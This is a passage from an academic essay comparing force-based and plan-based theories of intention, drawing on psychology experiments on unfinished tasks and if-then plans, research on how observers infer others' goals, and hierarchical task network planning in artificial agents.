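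The combined model doesn't settle whether desires control action, because the forces at the bottom are not desires. Someone's fingers drift towards the mirrored pattern even when she wants to keep them parallel, which isn't irrational. The strength c_int is not obviously a measure of desire either. In Maslovat and colleagues' experiment, the startling noise also shortened the change of pattern itself, from 588 to 506 milliseconds. A larger c_int would have that effect in the model, but the noise is unlikely to have made anyone want the new pattern more.

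## What do experiments say about plans and tensions in human action?

The finger-switching experiments measured changes that take less than a second, but Ana's intention to return her book has to last from breakfast until noon. Lewin's claim that an intention creates a lasting tension applies on this longer scale. If he was right, people who have to stop halfway through a task should still be under tension. To look for signs of this tension, his students tested whether people remembered unfinished tasks better than finished ones, and whether they went back to the unfinished ones when they got the chance.

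### Remembering and resuming unfinished tasks

Bluma Zeigarnik looked for the first sign, better memory for unfinished tasks, in 1927. She gave 32 people about twenty small tasks each, interrupted them on half the tasks, and afterwards asked which tasks they remembered. For each person, she divided the number of interrupted tasks recalled by the number of finished tasks recalled. The ratios averaged 1.9, so people seemed to remember nearly twice as many unfinished tasks as finished ones. Maria Ovsiankina looked for the second sign, a return to interrupted tasks, in 1928. She interrupted 28 people, left them free to do as they liked, and found a resumption rate of 91 per cent.

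*Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined 59 publications that followed these designs. The memory effect disappeared, with people recalling 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one across 38 publications. Ovsiankina's effect had stronger support, with an average resumption rate of 67 per cent across 21 publications.

Part of Zeigarnik's effect came from averaging each participant's ratio of interrupted to finished tasks recalled. Suppose two people each do sixteen tasks, half of them interrupted. One recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and the other recalls four and eight. Together they recall twelve of each kind, but their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, falsely suggesting an advantage for interrupted tasks. When Ghibellini and Meier instead divided her participants' average recall of interrupted tasks by their average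 recall of finished ones, they still got 1.61, so averaging the ratios explains only some of the difference.

They suggest that her participants were unusually absorbed in the tasks, partly because university professors were so respected at the time. Their own figures give this little support. The ratio was 0.88 when experimenters presented the tasks as a test of ability and 1.07 when they kept the atmosphere relaxed. In John Atkinson's 1953 study, the pattern depended on the person. People with a strong motive to achieve remembered more unfinished tasks under pressure, while people with a weak one did so when relaxed. Perhaps the effect requires both the right person and the right setting, but Lewin's theory says that every intention creates a tension, so the effect should not depend so much on either.

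The resumption rate is difficult to interpret. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a "chance rate" of 50 per cent, but they say that the studies have no common baseline, and there is no reason why someone without tension should resume half the time. A person alone in a room with a half-finished jigsaw may go back to it because there is nothing else to do. Some studies make boredom a less likely explanation. Mahler found in 1933 that people went back to an interrupted task even when she offered them interesting alternatives. In 2020 Birk and colleagues interrupted 875 players of an online game with a message that blamed the network and told them to wait sixty seconds. About 74 per cent dismissed the message and carried on, though they may have done so because they were enjoying the game.

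McGraw and Fiala (1982) interrupted people who were doing a jigsaw, and those who knew beforehand that they would be paid for taking part were less likely to finish it. The researchers argued that the payment had changed the goal from completing the puzzle to taking part in the study, which these people had already done. If this is right, whether a task is unfinished depends on what the person intended to do, not on the state of the puzzle. A plan theorist would expect this. Lewin could say the same about his tensions, but he would first have to specify the content of the intention.

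Both models predict that people will resume interrupted tasks, so resumption doesn't favor either one. People should go back to a task if they have a stable intention and steps still to carry out, as in a plan model, or if they are under tension, as in a force model. The memory effect would have been better evidence for Lewin, because a plan model doesn't require people to remember unfinished tasks better when asked to list their tasks. Its failure counts against his version of the force model. It doesn't count against Atkinson and Birch's version, in which tendencies persist until people act on them, because that version includes no claim about memory.

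Experiments on remembering to respond to a cue come closer to Lewin's example of the letter and the postbox. Researchers told people to press Q if they saw the word "corn" or "dancer" during another task. Some people saw these words four times and others never saw them. The researchers then said that this part was over and showed everyone the words. People who had never had the chance to press Q were more likely to press it by mistake, as they should be if nothing had discharged the tension. But later experiments held fulfilment constant by letting everyone respond to only one of the two words, and varied how often they did so. People who had responded more often found it easier to stop. The number of responses seems to matter, rather than whether the person has fulfilled the intention, which is not what Lewin's theory predicts.

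### Making a plan instead of finishing

On Lewin's theory, making a plan for a task should leave the tension as it was, because the task is still undone. Masicampo and Baumeister (2011), in *Consider it done!*, tested the effect of planning in a series of studies where people thought about unfulfilled goals and then did an unrelated task. The goals caused intrusive thoughts while people were reading, kept words related to the goals easily accessible, and lowered people's scores on anagrams. When people were allowed to make specific plans for their goals, all these effects went away.

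Working out the steps of a plan did not help people who were not committed to taking them, which fits the distinction between a recipe and an adopted plan. In the anagram study, the people who later carried out their plans were the ones whose minds had stopped returning to the goal. People did not seem to need to feel better about the goal for a plan to help. Masicampo and Baumeister concluded that a plan suspends the drive towards a goal until the time the plan specifies.

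The result is hard to explain with a model in which only fulfilment discharges a tension. A follower of Lewin can reply that planning ties the tension to an occasion, so that it stays inactive until the occasion comes. Lewin had already accepted that a tension may not move a person to act until an opportunity appears. But this reply makes the tension's effect depend on what the person has planned, so the explanation needs the plan as well as the tension.

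Sinhababu's account can partly explain the result without a separate state of being settled. Suppose again that Ana's desire to return the book has a strength of 10. Before she has a plan, thinking about the errand might raise her chance of success by 0.4, so his formula gives a force of 10 × 0.4 = 4 towards thinking about it. Once she has a plan, more thought might add only 0.05, so the force drops to 0.5. This explains why she would stop working on the problem. It is less convincing for intrusive thoughts, since people don't choose to have them for their usefulness. Sinhababu also says that desires direct attention automatically, and Ana still wants to return the book as much as she did before she had a plan.

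Bratman's theory fits the findings more easily, since Masicampo and Baumeister seem to have measured some of the attention people save by settling a matter in advance.

The evidence that unfulfilled goals interfere with other tasks is mixed. Garrison (2015), in *Investigating the Maintenance of Unfulfilled Goals Overtime*, told some participants that they would have to form impressions of possible roommates later in the session. Either immediately or after a few minutes' pause, they did a memory task that required them to hold back a habitual response. In two experiments, they did no worse than people without the goal. The experiments did not test the effect of planning, and they may not be a fair test of interference either, because the participants knew when they would pursue the goal and could leave it until then, much as if they already had a plan.

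Garrison's experiments also did not use goals that people already had. Michel-Kröhler, Wessa and Berti (2023), in *Experimental induction of state rumination*, asked people to concentrate on an unresolved personal goal that still bothered them. Across four experiments with 468 participants, the results were mixed but on the whole confirmed that the instruction made people ruminate. Unfulfilled goals may interfere mainly when people care about them.

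Subtler methods have been less successful at showing the effects of fulfilling a goal. According to *Many Labs 5*, Albarracín and colleagues (2008) used cues to activate a general goal of being active or inactive in 98 people, and found that the goal affected later responses if people had not already satisfied it. Sonnleitner and Voracek (2015) repeated the procedure with 105 people and did not find the predicted pattern.

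### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes a goal intention, such as "I want to return the book", from an implementation intention, which has the form "If situation Y arises, I will do Z." Ana's intention to start walking if the bus has not come by 11:40 is an implementation intention. It corresponds to one entry in the partial function that represents her plan.

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis covered 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports that forming an if-then plan improved goal attainment in these tests by an average of d = 0.65, where d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. Most of the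 comparison groups had formed goal intentions, which help on their own, so the effect size mostly measures what the if-then plan added.

*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covers 642 tests. Average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. At the lower end, the average planner does better than only about 61 per cent of people who did not plan. Effects were larger when people used the if-then form, when they were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan.

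If-then plans do little for people who hardly want the goal, and they can fail to overcome a strong habit. When Webb, Sheeran and Luszczynska (2009) had smokers form plans for resisting cigarettes, the plans helped those with weak or moderate habits but not those with strong ones.

Webb and Sheeran (2008) found that if-then plans changed how readily the cue came to mind and how closely people associated it with the response. The plans barely changed how strongly people intended to reach their goals or how confident they were of reaching them, so they do not seem to work simply by making people want the goal more, as a force theorist might suspect. People with equally strong goals did different things depending on whether they had planned, which is some of the best evidence against a model that explains action only by the strength of motivation.

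The effect of if-then plans is not evidence against every desire-belief account. Sinhababu requires an intention to make a person ready to act without further reasoning, and an if-then plan does this. He could say that planning connects a desire to a belief about when to act without changing the desire's strength.

It is less clear whether an if-then plan works as a conditional step in a larger plan or as a trained link from cue to response. If it is a conditional step, its effect should depend on the goal, so Ana should not start walking at 11:40 if the librarian has already renewed her book by telephone. If it is a trained link, she might start walking at 11:40 anyway, just as someone who sees a familiar turning can head towards an old address.

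Gollwitzer's account has elements of both. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on intention, Schmitz and Gollwitzer call the result "strategic automaticity", in which a person deliberately hands control of an action to a cue. The cue becomes easier to notice once the goal is active, and it is also linked to the response. People can form an if-then plan with a single decision, whereas a habit takes many repetitions, so "trained" does not quite describe this link.

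The evidence on if-then plans is also mixed. They work better for people who are committed to the goal, as we would expect of a contingency in a plan. But *Strengthening Encoding via Implementation Intention Formation Increases Prospective Memory Commission Errors* (2013) reports that people who form such plans are more likely to keep responding to a cue by mistake after the task is over. Perhaps the plan creates a link between cue and response that then operates partly by itself. This would explain why if-then plans are so useful for things people tend to forget and why they aren't always easy to drop.

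The evidence that the response becomes fully automatic is weaker. Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001) had people press a button when they saw a number but not when they saw a letter. Those who had planned to respond especially fast to one number did so, even while doing a second task. But in one of these experiments, participants did not rate the harder version of the second task as significantly more demanding than the easier one, so that task may not have taken enough attention to show that the response needed none. *The Best Laid Plans* describes a later study that used the same kind of task and found no effect of if-then plans on reaction times, whether or not people were generally good planners.

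### Making coffee without explicit goals

If-then plans add one step to what people already know how to do. Most of Ana's morning consists of familiar routines, such as making breakfast. Two computer models of making a hot drink differ on whether such routines need a stored hierarchy.

In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (2000), Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice described a model that prepares instant coffee using a hierarchy of schemas, or stored routines. The schema for making coffee is at the top, with schemas for adding coffee, sugar and milk below it, and simple actions like picking up and pouring at the bottom. Each schema serves a goal, and some goals can be met by more than one schema. For example, sugar can come from a packet or a bowl.

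The schemas in this model are organized as a plan, but they compete for control by strength of activation. A schema's activation rises with support from the schema above it and with the sight of suitable objects, and falls as rival schemas inhibit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a schema needs 5 units of activation to take control. The coffee schema gives "add sugar" 4 units and the sight of the sugar bowl gives it 2, so it takes control. If the person is distracted and the coffee schema's support drops to 1, "add sugar" has only 3 units, and she may reach for something else in front of her.

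In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut (2004) built a neural network that made coffee and tea without schemas or explicit goal units. At each step, the network received a description of the object in view and the object in hand, plus a copy of its internal state from the previous step, and produced the next action. They trained it on correct sequences until it could perform them by itself.

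The difficult part of the task is knowing what to do after adding the sugar. The movements for adding it are the same for both drinks, but the next step may be to add cream to the coffee or to drink the tea, and the objects in view may not show which is right. The network therefore had to keep information about which drink it was making while it added the sugar, and it did this through small differences in its internal state. When Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to that state, the network made errors that resembled absent-minded slips, such as putting cream in tea. With more noise, its behaviour broke down into fragments, as happens in some patients whose brain damage has left them unable to organise everyday tasks.

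Botvinick and Plaut thought that these small differences were an advantage over a strict hierarchy. A waiter, for example, might add different amounts of sugar for different customers. If he had a separate schema for each amount, nothing would show how similar they are. If he had a single schema, something would have to adjust it for each customer. In the network, the internal states for the different versions overlap, so it can use what they share and still keep them apart.

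In *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior* (2006), Cooper and Shallice replied that explicit goals give behaviour a flexibility that the network lacked. If two routines serve the same goal, a person can substitute one for the other even in a sequence where she has never done so. If somebody has already put sugar in the cup, she can skip that step because its goal has been achieved. The network had learned which action usually comes next, so how well it coped with such changes depended on the sequences in its training. In further simulations, Cooper and Shallice found that the network did not reproduce some of the errors that people make.

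Botvinick and Plaut defended the network as an account of routine behaviour in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006). In a final reply, Cooper and Shallice maintained that structured representations could not be dismissed so easily. The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a model can be right about habits even if it cannot account for improvisation. But people move in and out of routine while making a single cup of coffee, for example when they find that the milk has gone off, and a theory has to explain how.

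Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma (2005) tested a prediction of the network by having people make coffee many times and interrupting them at different points. In the network, information about the overall task is most vulnerable in the middle of a subtask, when it matters least to the action at hand. People made more slips after interruptions in the middle of a subtask than at its end, although one might expect an interruption to do most harm just before the person has to decide what comes next. This supports the idea that people carry the context of a routine in a state that changes as they go along, though a hierarchical model might produce the same pattern if the activation of its upper levels also fades and recovers.

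The network removes one argument for plan models, because it shows that the orderly, nested structure of a person's routine is not proof that she has a tree of goals stored in her head. A system without one can behave in the same way. The network gives little support to force models either, since it has no competing desires. Evidence for explicit goals has to come from what people do when the routine no longer fits. Cooper, Nicolas Ruh and Denis Mareschal (2014) later combined the two approaches in the goal circuit model, a network with goal units that can direct a well-practised sequence, although the sequence can also run without goals.

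### How people choose subgoals

When a task isn't routine, people have to work out for themselves how to divide it, which can save a lot of effort. If a journey has six junctions with three exits each, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible routes. Someone who first chooses a place to reach after three junctions has only 27 routes to consider for each half, or 54 in all. The saving depends on choosing a sensible place, since a bad choice could take her out of her way.

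In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Alec Solway and colleagues (2014) worked out mathematically the best way to divide a set of tasks, which is roughly the one that allows the shortest description of good behaviour across all of them. They then ran four experiments to test whether people find this division. In one, people learned their way around an imaginary town by making deliveries, then chose where to put a bus stop. They tended to put it at the bottleneck between two parts of the town, where the best division falls. In another, people solved a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. When two solutions were equally short, they preferred the one that crossed fewer of the theory's boundaries. The puzzle result is more telling because nobody had asked people to name a subgoal.

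In *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*, Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023) propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the resulting route much worse. Many theories would make the same prediction for a town with an obvious bottleneck, so the researchers used a much wider range of layouts. They computed their theory's predictions for 11,117 networks of locations, then selected 30 at random and asked 806 people about the subgoals they would use.

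People's answers fitted this theory better than two rival theories of the best way to divide a task. They fitted a simple rule of thumb even better, which is to choose places with high betweenness centrality. The betweenness of a place is the number of shortest routes between other places that pass through it. For example, a town might have four places on each side of a river and one bridge, with a direct path from every place to the bridge and to the other places on its own side. The shortest route between two places on opposite banks always crosses the bridge. There are 16 such pairs, so the bridge has a betweenness of 16, while every other place has a betweenness of 0. Correa and colleagues found that this rule approximates their theory's recommendations well, so people may get most of the benefit without doing the theory's calculation.

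These results support Bratman's premise that people plan as they do because thinking takes time and effort. A force model that starts from a fixed set of desires does not predict where people will set subgoals. It can accommodate subgoals once they are set, since someone who believes that the bridge is on her way will want to get to it. But the strength of her desire to cross the river does not explain why she thought of the bridge first.

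In *Exploring the Hierarchical Structure of Human Plans via Program Generation* (2025), Correa and colleagues studied how people divide tasks by asking them to write small programs that guided a character through a sequence of moves. A program could contain named subroutines, so the researchers could see the hierarchy directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. People favoured programs that were short and used few moves, but they reused subroutines more than either preference could explain. They seem to like building a plan from parts they already have, as one would expect if people keep a store of recipes.

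The strongest test of whether a subgoal is just another attraction comes from a delivery game. In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues (2011) had people drive a truck to pick up a package and take it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place that was further from the truck but left the total journey the same length. These jumps still produced a brain response like the one that follows bad news about a reward. People were evidently tracking their progress towards the package as well as the house.

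If the package attracted participants in its own right, they should also have preferred closer packages. Suppose one package is 2 units from the participant and 8 from the house, while another is 6 from the participant and 4 from the house. Both journeys are 10 units long, but if nearer goals pull harder, participants should choose the first package. When Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues let participants choose between packages, their choices depended on the length of the whole journey, and the distance to the package made no difference. This counts against a vector model in which each subgoal exerts its own pull. Sinhababu's account can accommodate the result, because on his view a desire for a means adds no force to the desire for the end.

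## Do people read the intentions of others as forces or as plans?

Suppose Ben sees Ana crossing the square and wonders where she is going. He might think of her as drawn towards the café, or as taking the first step of an errand. How he represents her intention is a separate question from what it is, since he could guess her destination every time and still be wrong about the nature of her intention. People make similar mistakes about physical objects. Talmy (2000), in *Force Dynamics in Language and Cognition*, points out that "the ball kept rolling" can describe a ball as tending towards rest while the wind drives it on, although in modern physics the ball has no such tendency.

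Evidence about how observers read intentions still bears on the dispute, because philosophers rely on ordinary judgements about who intends what when they test accounts of intention against cases like the linked video games. People also predict one another fairly well, so they must be responding to something real in how others act, although a rough substitute for the truth might be enough to make those predictions.

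### Pushing, letting and refraining

The linguist Talmy analysed how English describes one thing acting on another. He calls the thing whose behaviour is at issue the Agonist and the thing that opposes it the Antagonist. The Agonist tends either to act or to rest, and it follows that tendency unless the Antagonist is stronger.

English uses the same pattern for conflicts within a person. "He didn't close the door" means only that he left it open, but "he refrained from closing the door" also implies that he felt an urge to close it and a stronger inhibition against doing so. For Talmy, the Agonist is the part of the person that has the desire, and the Antagonist is a sense of responsibility or propriety that seems to have come from other people's values. His analysis resembles Sripada's division between impulsive and deliberative desires, but it describes how English speakers talk, and they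 might talk this way even if the mind had no such parts.

The pattern also applies between people. "She's got to go to the park" and "she gets to go to the park" can describe the same visit, but in the first, someone with authority overcomes her reluctance, and in the second, nothing stops her from doing what she wants.

All these expressions indicate whether a person acts with or against her inclination, but not her purpose, which English expresses with other words, such as "in order to" and "so that". Talmy was looking for the vocabulary of force, so his examples show that people can describe motives as forces, not that they usually do.

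Wolff (2007), in *Representing Causation*, turned this analysis into a vector model that experiments could test. One arrow represents the force that acts on something, another represents that thing's own tendency, and people compare the two arrows and their resultant with the direction of a possible outcome. If Ana's wish is her own tendency and Ben's influence is the outside force, the model distinguishes four descriptions:

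| Description | Ana wants to go to the library | Ben urges her to go | She goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben makes Ana go | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben helps Ana go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben prevents Ana from going | Yes | No, he urges her not to | No |
| Ana goes despite Ben | Yes | No, he urges her not to | Yes |

Wolff showed people realistic animations in which a physics simulator calculated every movement from forces he had chosen. People's descriptions of the animations depended on several forces, and they seemed to judge the resultant force by a rough qualitative rule. In the last two of his six experiments, Wolff extended the model to social causation, treating a person's wish as a force in some direction, and found that the model still applied.

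These results support the vector model as an account of words like "make", "help" and "prevent". To choose among those words, Ben only needs to know which way Ana is inclined. He would use "help" whether she was returning a book or meeting a friend, so the experiments don't show how he represents the rest of her intention. One person's influence can also change another's inclination. If Ben persuades a reluctant Ana to go, she ends up wanting to, and it is no longer clear whether he made her go or helped her.

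### Two triangles on a white screen

People see forces in movement even when nobody asks them to describe it in words. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Latent Force Representation in Human Perception of Social Interactions*, used short animations of two triangles that seemed to hug, fight, follow each other and so on. They modelled each triangle's movement as the sum of two forces. One depends on the other triangle, and the other, which they call self-propelled, comes from the triangle's own intention. Both forces follow an equation that physicists use for particles:

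F(r) = 48ε(σ¹²/r¹³ − βσ⁶/r⁷).

Here r is a distance, and σ, ε and β are numbers the researchers estimated from the triangles' paths. The first term is larger at short distances, where the force repels, and the second is larger at long distances, where the force attracts. With β = 1, the two terms balance when r = σ, so a triangle that accompanies another would stay at about that distance.

Seventy students watched three animations at a time and picked the odd one out. From their choices, the researchers calculated how different each of 27 interactions seemed from the others. The force model's predictions correlated at 0.50 with these judgements. The correlation was 0.34 for simple features such as speed and distance, 0.33 for a neural network trained on similar animations, and 0.14 for the meanings of the words for the interactions. People's judgements were consistent enough for a perfect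 model to reach about 0.81.

In a second study, Yun and colleagues kept one figure's path and recalculated the other's using forces from a different interaction, for instance putting the forces of "accompany" into "escape". The 108 students chose from ten labels. They picked the label that matched the new forces 15 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, and picked the original label no more often than chance. So the forces changed what people saw, but only slightly. Even with the unaltered animations, people chose the expected label only 32 per cent of the time.

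None of the rival models inferred the triangles' goals, so the study doesn't compare forces with plans. The blank background also favoured the force model because, with no walls or doors, a triangle whose goal is to reach another moves straight towards it, and an observer doesn't need to think about a route.

### Working backwards from a path

In an approach called inverse planning, the observer asks which goal would make the observed path a sensible one. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that observers expect people to plan approximately rationally, given their goals and what they believe. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

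P(goal | path) = P(path | goal) × P(goal) / P(path).

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(path | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to take that path. P(path) is the sum of P(path | goal) × P(goal) over all possible goals.

Suppose the café is behind a long railing whose only gap is at the west end, and the bus stop is to the east. Ana is carrying a library book, so Ben initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance she is going to the bus stop and a 30 per cent chance she is going to the café. Then she takes a step west.

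To apply the rule, Ben needs to know how likely that step is under each goal. Suppose the probability of a step is proportional to e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of steps she would have left after it. If she wants coffee, a step west leaves 10 steps and a step east leaves 12, so she goes west with a probability of about 0.88. If she wants the bus, the distances are reversed and she goes west with a probability of about 0.12. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.264 for the café and 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 for the bus stop, so the probability that she is going to the café is 0.264/0.348, or 76 per cent. A second step west raises it to 96 per cent.

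If the gap were at the east end instead, a step west would be a detour for both goals. The step would have a probability of 0.12 whichever goal Ana had, so the probability that she was going to the café would stay at 30 per cent. Her movement is the same wherever the gap is, so Ben can't draw the right conclusion from her speed and direction alone. A force model could do as well only if, like Lewin's, it measured directions along the route the person has in mind.

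Baker and colleagues showed people a figure moving through simple mazes with three possible goals. Some barriers had a gap and others were solid. People rated how likely each goal was when the figure was partway along its path. A model in which the figure could change its goal fitted these ratings better than a model with a single fixed goal or a rule based only on the figure's latest movement. After seeing more of the path, people also judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already tested models on both kinds of judgement in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*. In *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used a still earlier version of the approach to give a qualitative account of inferences that infants make before they can speak.

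*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) provides the most direct comparison between inverse planning and reading motion. It extended inverse planning to figures that have goals about each other, such as helping or hindering. People's judgements fitted this model better than one based on perceptual cues. Such cues might mislead an observer because someone who wants to help Ana, for example, may have to walk away from her to open a gate.

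"Planning" has a weaker meaning in this research than in Bratman's theory, though. The simulated figure has a goal and some beliefs, and at each step it tends to choose what brings the goal closer, but it never settles on a route and sticks to it. Sinhababu could describe the figure as having a strong desire and beliefs about how to satisfy it. The maze experiments therefore show that observers take account of the figure's beliefs about means, and not just a pull towards a place, but they don't show that observers see the figure as settled on a course of action.

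### Plans that go wrong

Observers can also recognise a goal that the person never reaches. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2020) models this with a simulated agent that plans only a limited way ahead, carries out that part, and then plans again. In one setting, the agent collects keys to open the doors on the way to a gem. It may use a key too early and later get stuck. A perfect planner who wanted that gem would never do this, so an observer who assumed perfect planning would rule the gem out as the goal. If the observer instead expects people to act on partial plans, they can conclude that the agent wanted the gem but didn't think far enough ahead.

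This is closer to Bratman's account, since the agent follows a partial plan for a while without recalculating everything. The evidence that people attribute partial plans is weaker than the evidence that they attribute goals, because an observer can often explain the same mistake by a false belief. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to make clear that the agent knew about both doors.

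Observers also need to distinguish what someone was trying to do from whether it made a difference. If Ben moves a bicycle out of Ana's way and she was going to walk round it anyway, he meant to help but hardly helped. A 2026 model by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg uses inverse planning to infer the intention and simulates what would have happened otherwise. They argue that judgements of responsibility for helping and hindering depend on both the intention and this comparison.

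### Means and side effects

In some moral judgements, the forces are the same but the plans differ. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track. The side track loops back to the five, so something must also stop the trolley. In one version, the body of a heavy man standing on the loop will stop it. In the other, a heavy weight will stop it, but a man is standing in front of the weight. In both versions the bystander throws the same switch, the trolley hits one man, and five people survive.

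In the first version, the plan works only if the trolley hits the man, so hitting him is a means. If he stepped off the track, the trolley would carry on round the loop and kill the five. In the second version, the plan would work just as well if he stepped off and lived, so hitting him is a foreseen side effect.

The legal scholar John Mikhail represents this difference with act trees, which he adapted from Goldman's. The chain of means runs up the trunk to the goal, and side effects go on branches. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he argues that people unconsciously build such a tree when they hear about a case, then apply rules to it. Roughly, they judge harm on the trunk to be worse than harm on a branch.

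In a 2007 internet study by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others, 56 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley when the man's body would stop it, and 72 per cent when the weight would. The gap was much larger between two more familiar cases in the same study, where 85 per cent approved of diverting a trolley onto an ordinary side track with one person on it and 12 per cent approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it.

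Force may explain some of that larger gap, since the agent acts on the victim on the footbridge but on the trolley at the switch. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene et al., 2009) found that people objected most when an agent both used someone as a means and pushed him using his own muscular force. Each factor had much less effect without the other. Observers therefore seem to use information about both the plan and the physical push. The looped track is a better test of the plan's own effect, which is modest there, because the agent acts on the trolley in both versions.

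A vector model that includes only the strengths and directions of the forces can't represent even this modest difference, but a desire-belief account can. On Sinhababu's view, the bystander in the first version wants the man to be hit as a means because he believes it will save the five. But this answer depends on the structure of the bystander's beliefs, and changing the strength of his desires wouldn't turn the side effect into a means.

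Observers usually have to infer this structure from what someone chose to do. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015) proposed that people do this by imagining that the agent cared about different things. If the bystander hadn't cared about the five, he would have had no reason to throw the switch, so he intended to save them. If he hadn't cared about the man on an ordinary side track, he would have thrown it anyway, so he didn't intend the man's death. The researchers used this idea to predict what people thought an agent intended and how permissible they found the act.

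Sydney Levine, Mikhail and Alan Leslie reported in *Presumed Innocent?* (2018) that when a story leaves an agent's plan unclear, people tend to assume that the agent was aiming at the good effect and that the bad one was a side effect. This supports Mikhail's claim that people go beyond the description they hear. It also means that two people can disagree about whether an act was permissible because they have imagined different plans.

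Moral judgement can in turn influence how people read someone's mind. In a 2003 experiment, Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Eighty-two per cent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. Bratman can allow that the chairman did harm intentionally without intending it, as the marathon runner wore down his trainers. But both versions of the chairman's plan have the same structure, with profit as the goal and the environmental impact as a side effect, so the plan can't explain why people judged them so differently.

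## How have artificial agents been built on plans, on forces and on both?

The programmer of an artificial agent can read the code to see whether it stores plans, adds up forces or does both, while someone who watches Ana cross the square has to guess what moves her. Working agents show what each design can do by itself and what its builders had to add. They don't settle what human intentions are, since Sinhababu accepts that people could build agents that fit Bratman's theory but denies that humans fit it.

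### Tasks, methods and actions

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning produces trees much like the one for Ana's errand. The planner starts from tasks to carry out, which can be primitive or compound. A primitive task is an action that the agent can execute directly. It has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are changes to the state of the world. *HDDL* (2019), which defines a common input language for these planners, explains that a compound task does not change the state itself but refers to methods for breaking it down. Each method specifies the task it applies to and a set of subtasks, and often has preconditions of its own. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes the finished tree as having compound tasks as its internal nodes and actions as its leaves.

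A programmer could give Ana's planner these methods:

| Compound task | The method applies if | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Return the book | she has the book and the library is open | get to the library; hand the book over |
| Get to the library | she is at home | walk to the stop; travel on from the stop |
| Travel on from the stop | a bus is there by 11:40 | board the bus; ride to the library |
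| Travel on from the stop | it is 11:40 and no bus has come | walk to the library |
| Hand the book over | the returns slot is open | push the book through the slot |

Suppose the planner runs at breakfast and predicts a bus at 11:30.

1. It replaces "return the book" with "get to the library" and "hand the book over".
2. It replaces "get to the library" with "walk to the stop" and "travel on from the stop".
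3. "Walk to the stop" is an action, so the planner applies its effect and continues from a predicted state in which Ana is at the stop.
4. A bus is there in that state, so the planner uses the bus method and adds "board the bus" and "ride to the library".
5. It replaces "hand the book over" with "push the book through the slot".

The output is a list of four actions with no branch for a late bus. The library of methods includes walking, but the planner chose between the methods at breakfast, using its prediction. If no bus has come by 11:40, Ana's program has to detect this and expand "travel on from the stop" again from the actual state, where only the walking method applies. The rest of the tree can stay as it is. Other planners produce plans with branches, like the partial function for Ana's morning, but they must work out cases that may never arise.

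A program can repair one part of a plan more easily if it has kept its tree of tasks and subtasks. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) represents a solution as a set of actions, their order, and a record of how the planner decomposed the tasks. From a list of actions alone, a program could detect that boarding had failed, but not that boarding was a way of getting to the library.

A precondition can also be true when the planner checks it and false when the agent acts. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) describes a robot that must ship an order and carry out maintenance, which closes the loading bay and later reopens it. The shipping method requires an open bay, but the loading action itself does not. Under HDDL's rule, the method's condition only has to hold at some point before the method starts. So the robot may check the bay, close it for maintenance, and load the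 order through the closed bay. In a small version with five actions, all 30 possible orderings count as solutions. An older planner, SHOP2, requires the condition to hold immediately before the method's first action, which leaves 19 of them. Oates shows how to get this stricter result from standard planners by adding a lock. Checking the condition closes the lock, and unrelated actions must wait until the method's first action opens it.

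### The cost of working it out

Ana's errand is easy to plan because its steps have a fixed order and there are few methods. Planning gets harder when an agent has several errands and can mix their steps. Two errands of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways. A program can instead track how many steps of each errand are done, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations for each state of the world. But ten such errands give about 26 billion combinations.

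In *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024) prove that this difficulty is general. They consider tasks that the planner has already broken down into several chains of actions. Deciding whether the actions can be executed in some order is NP-complete, even with at most five kinds of action and four states of the world. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A program can do so if the number of states and the number of chains are both limited.

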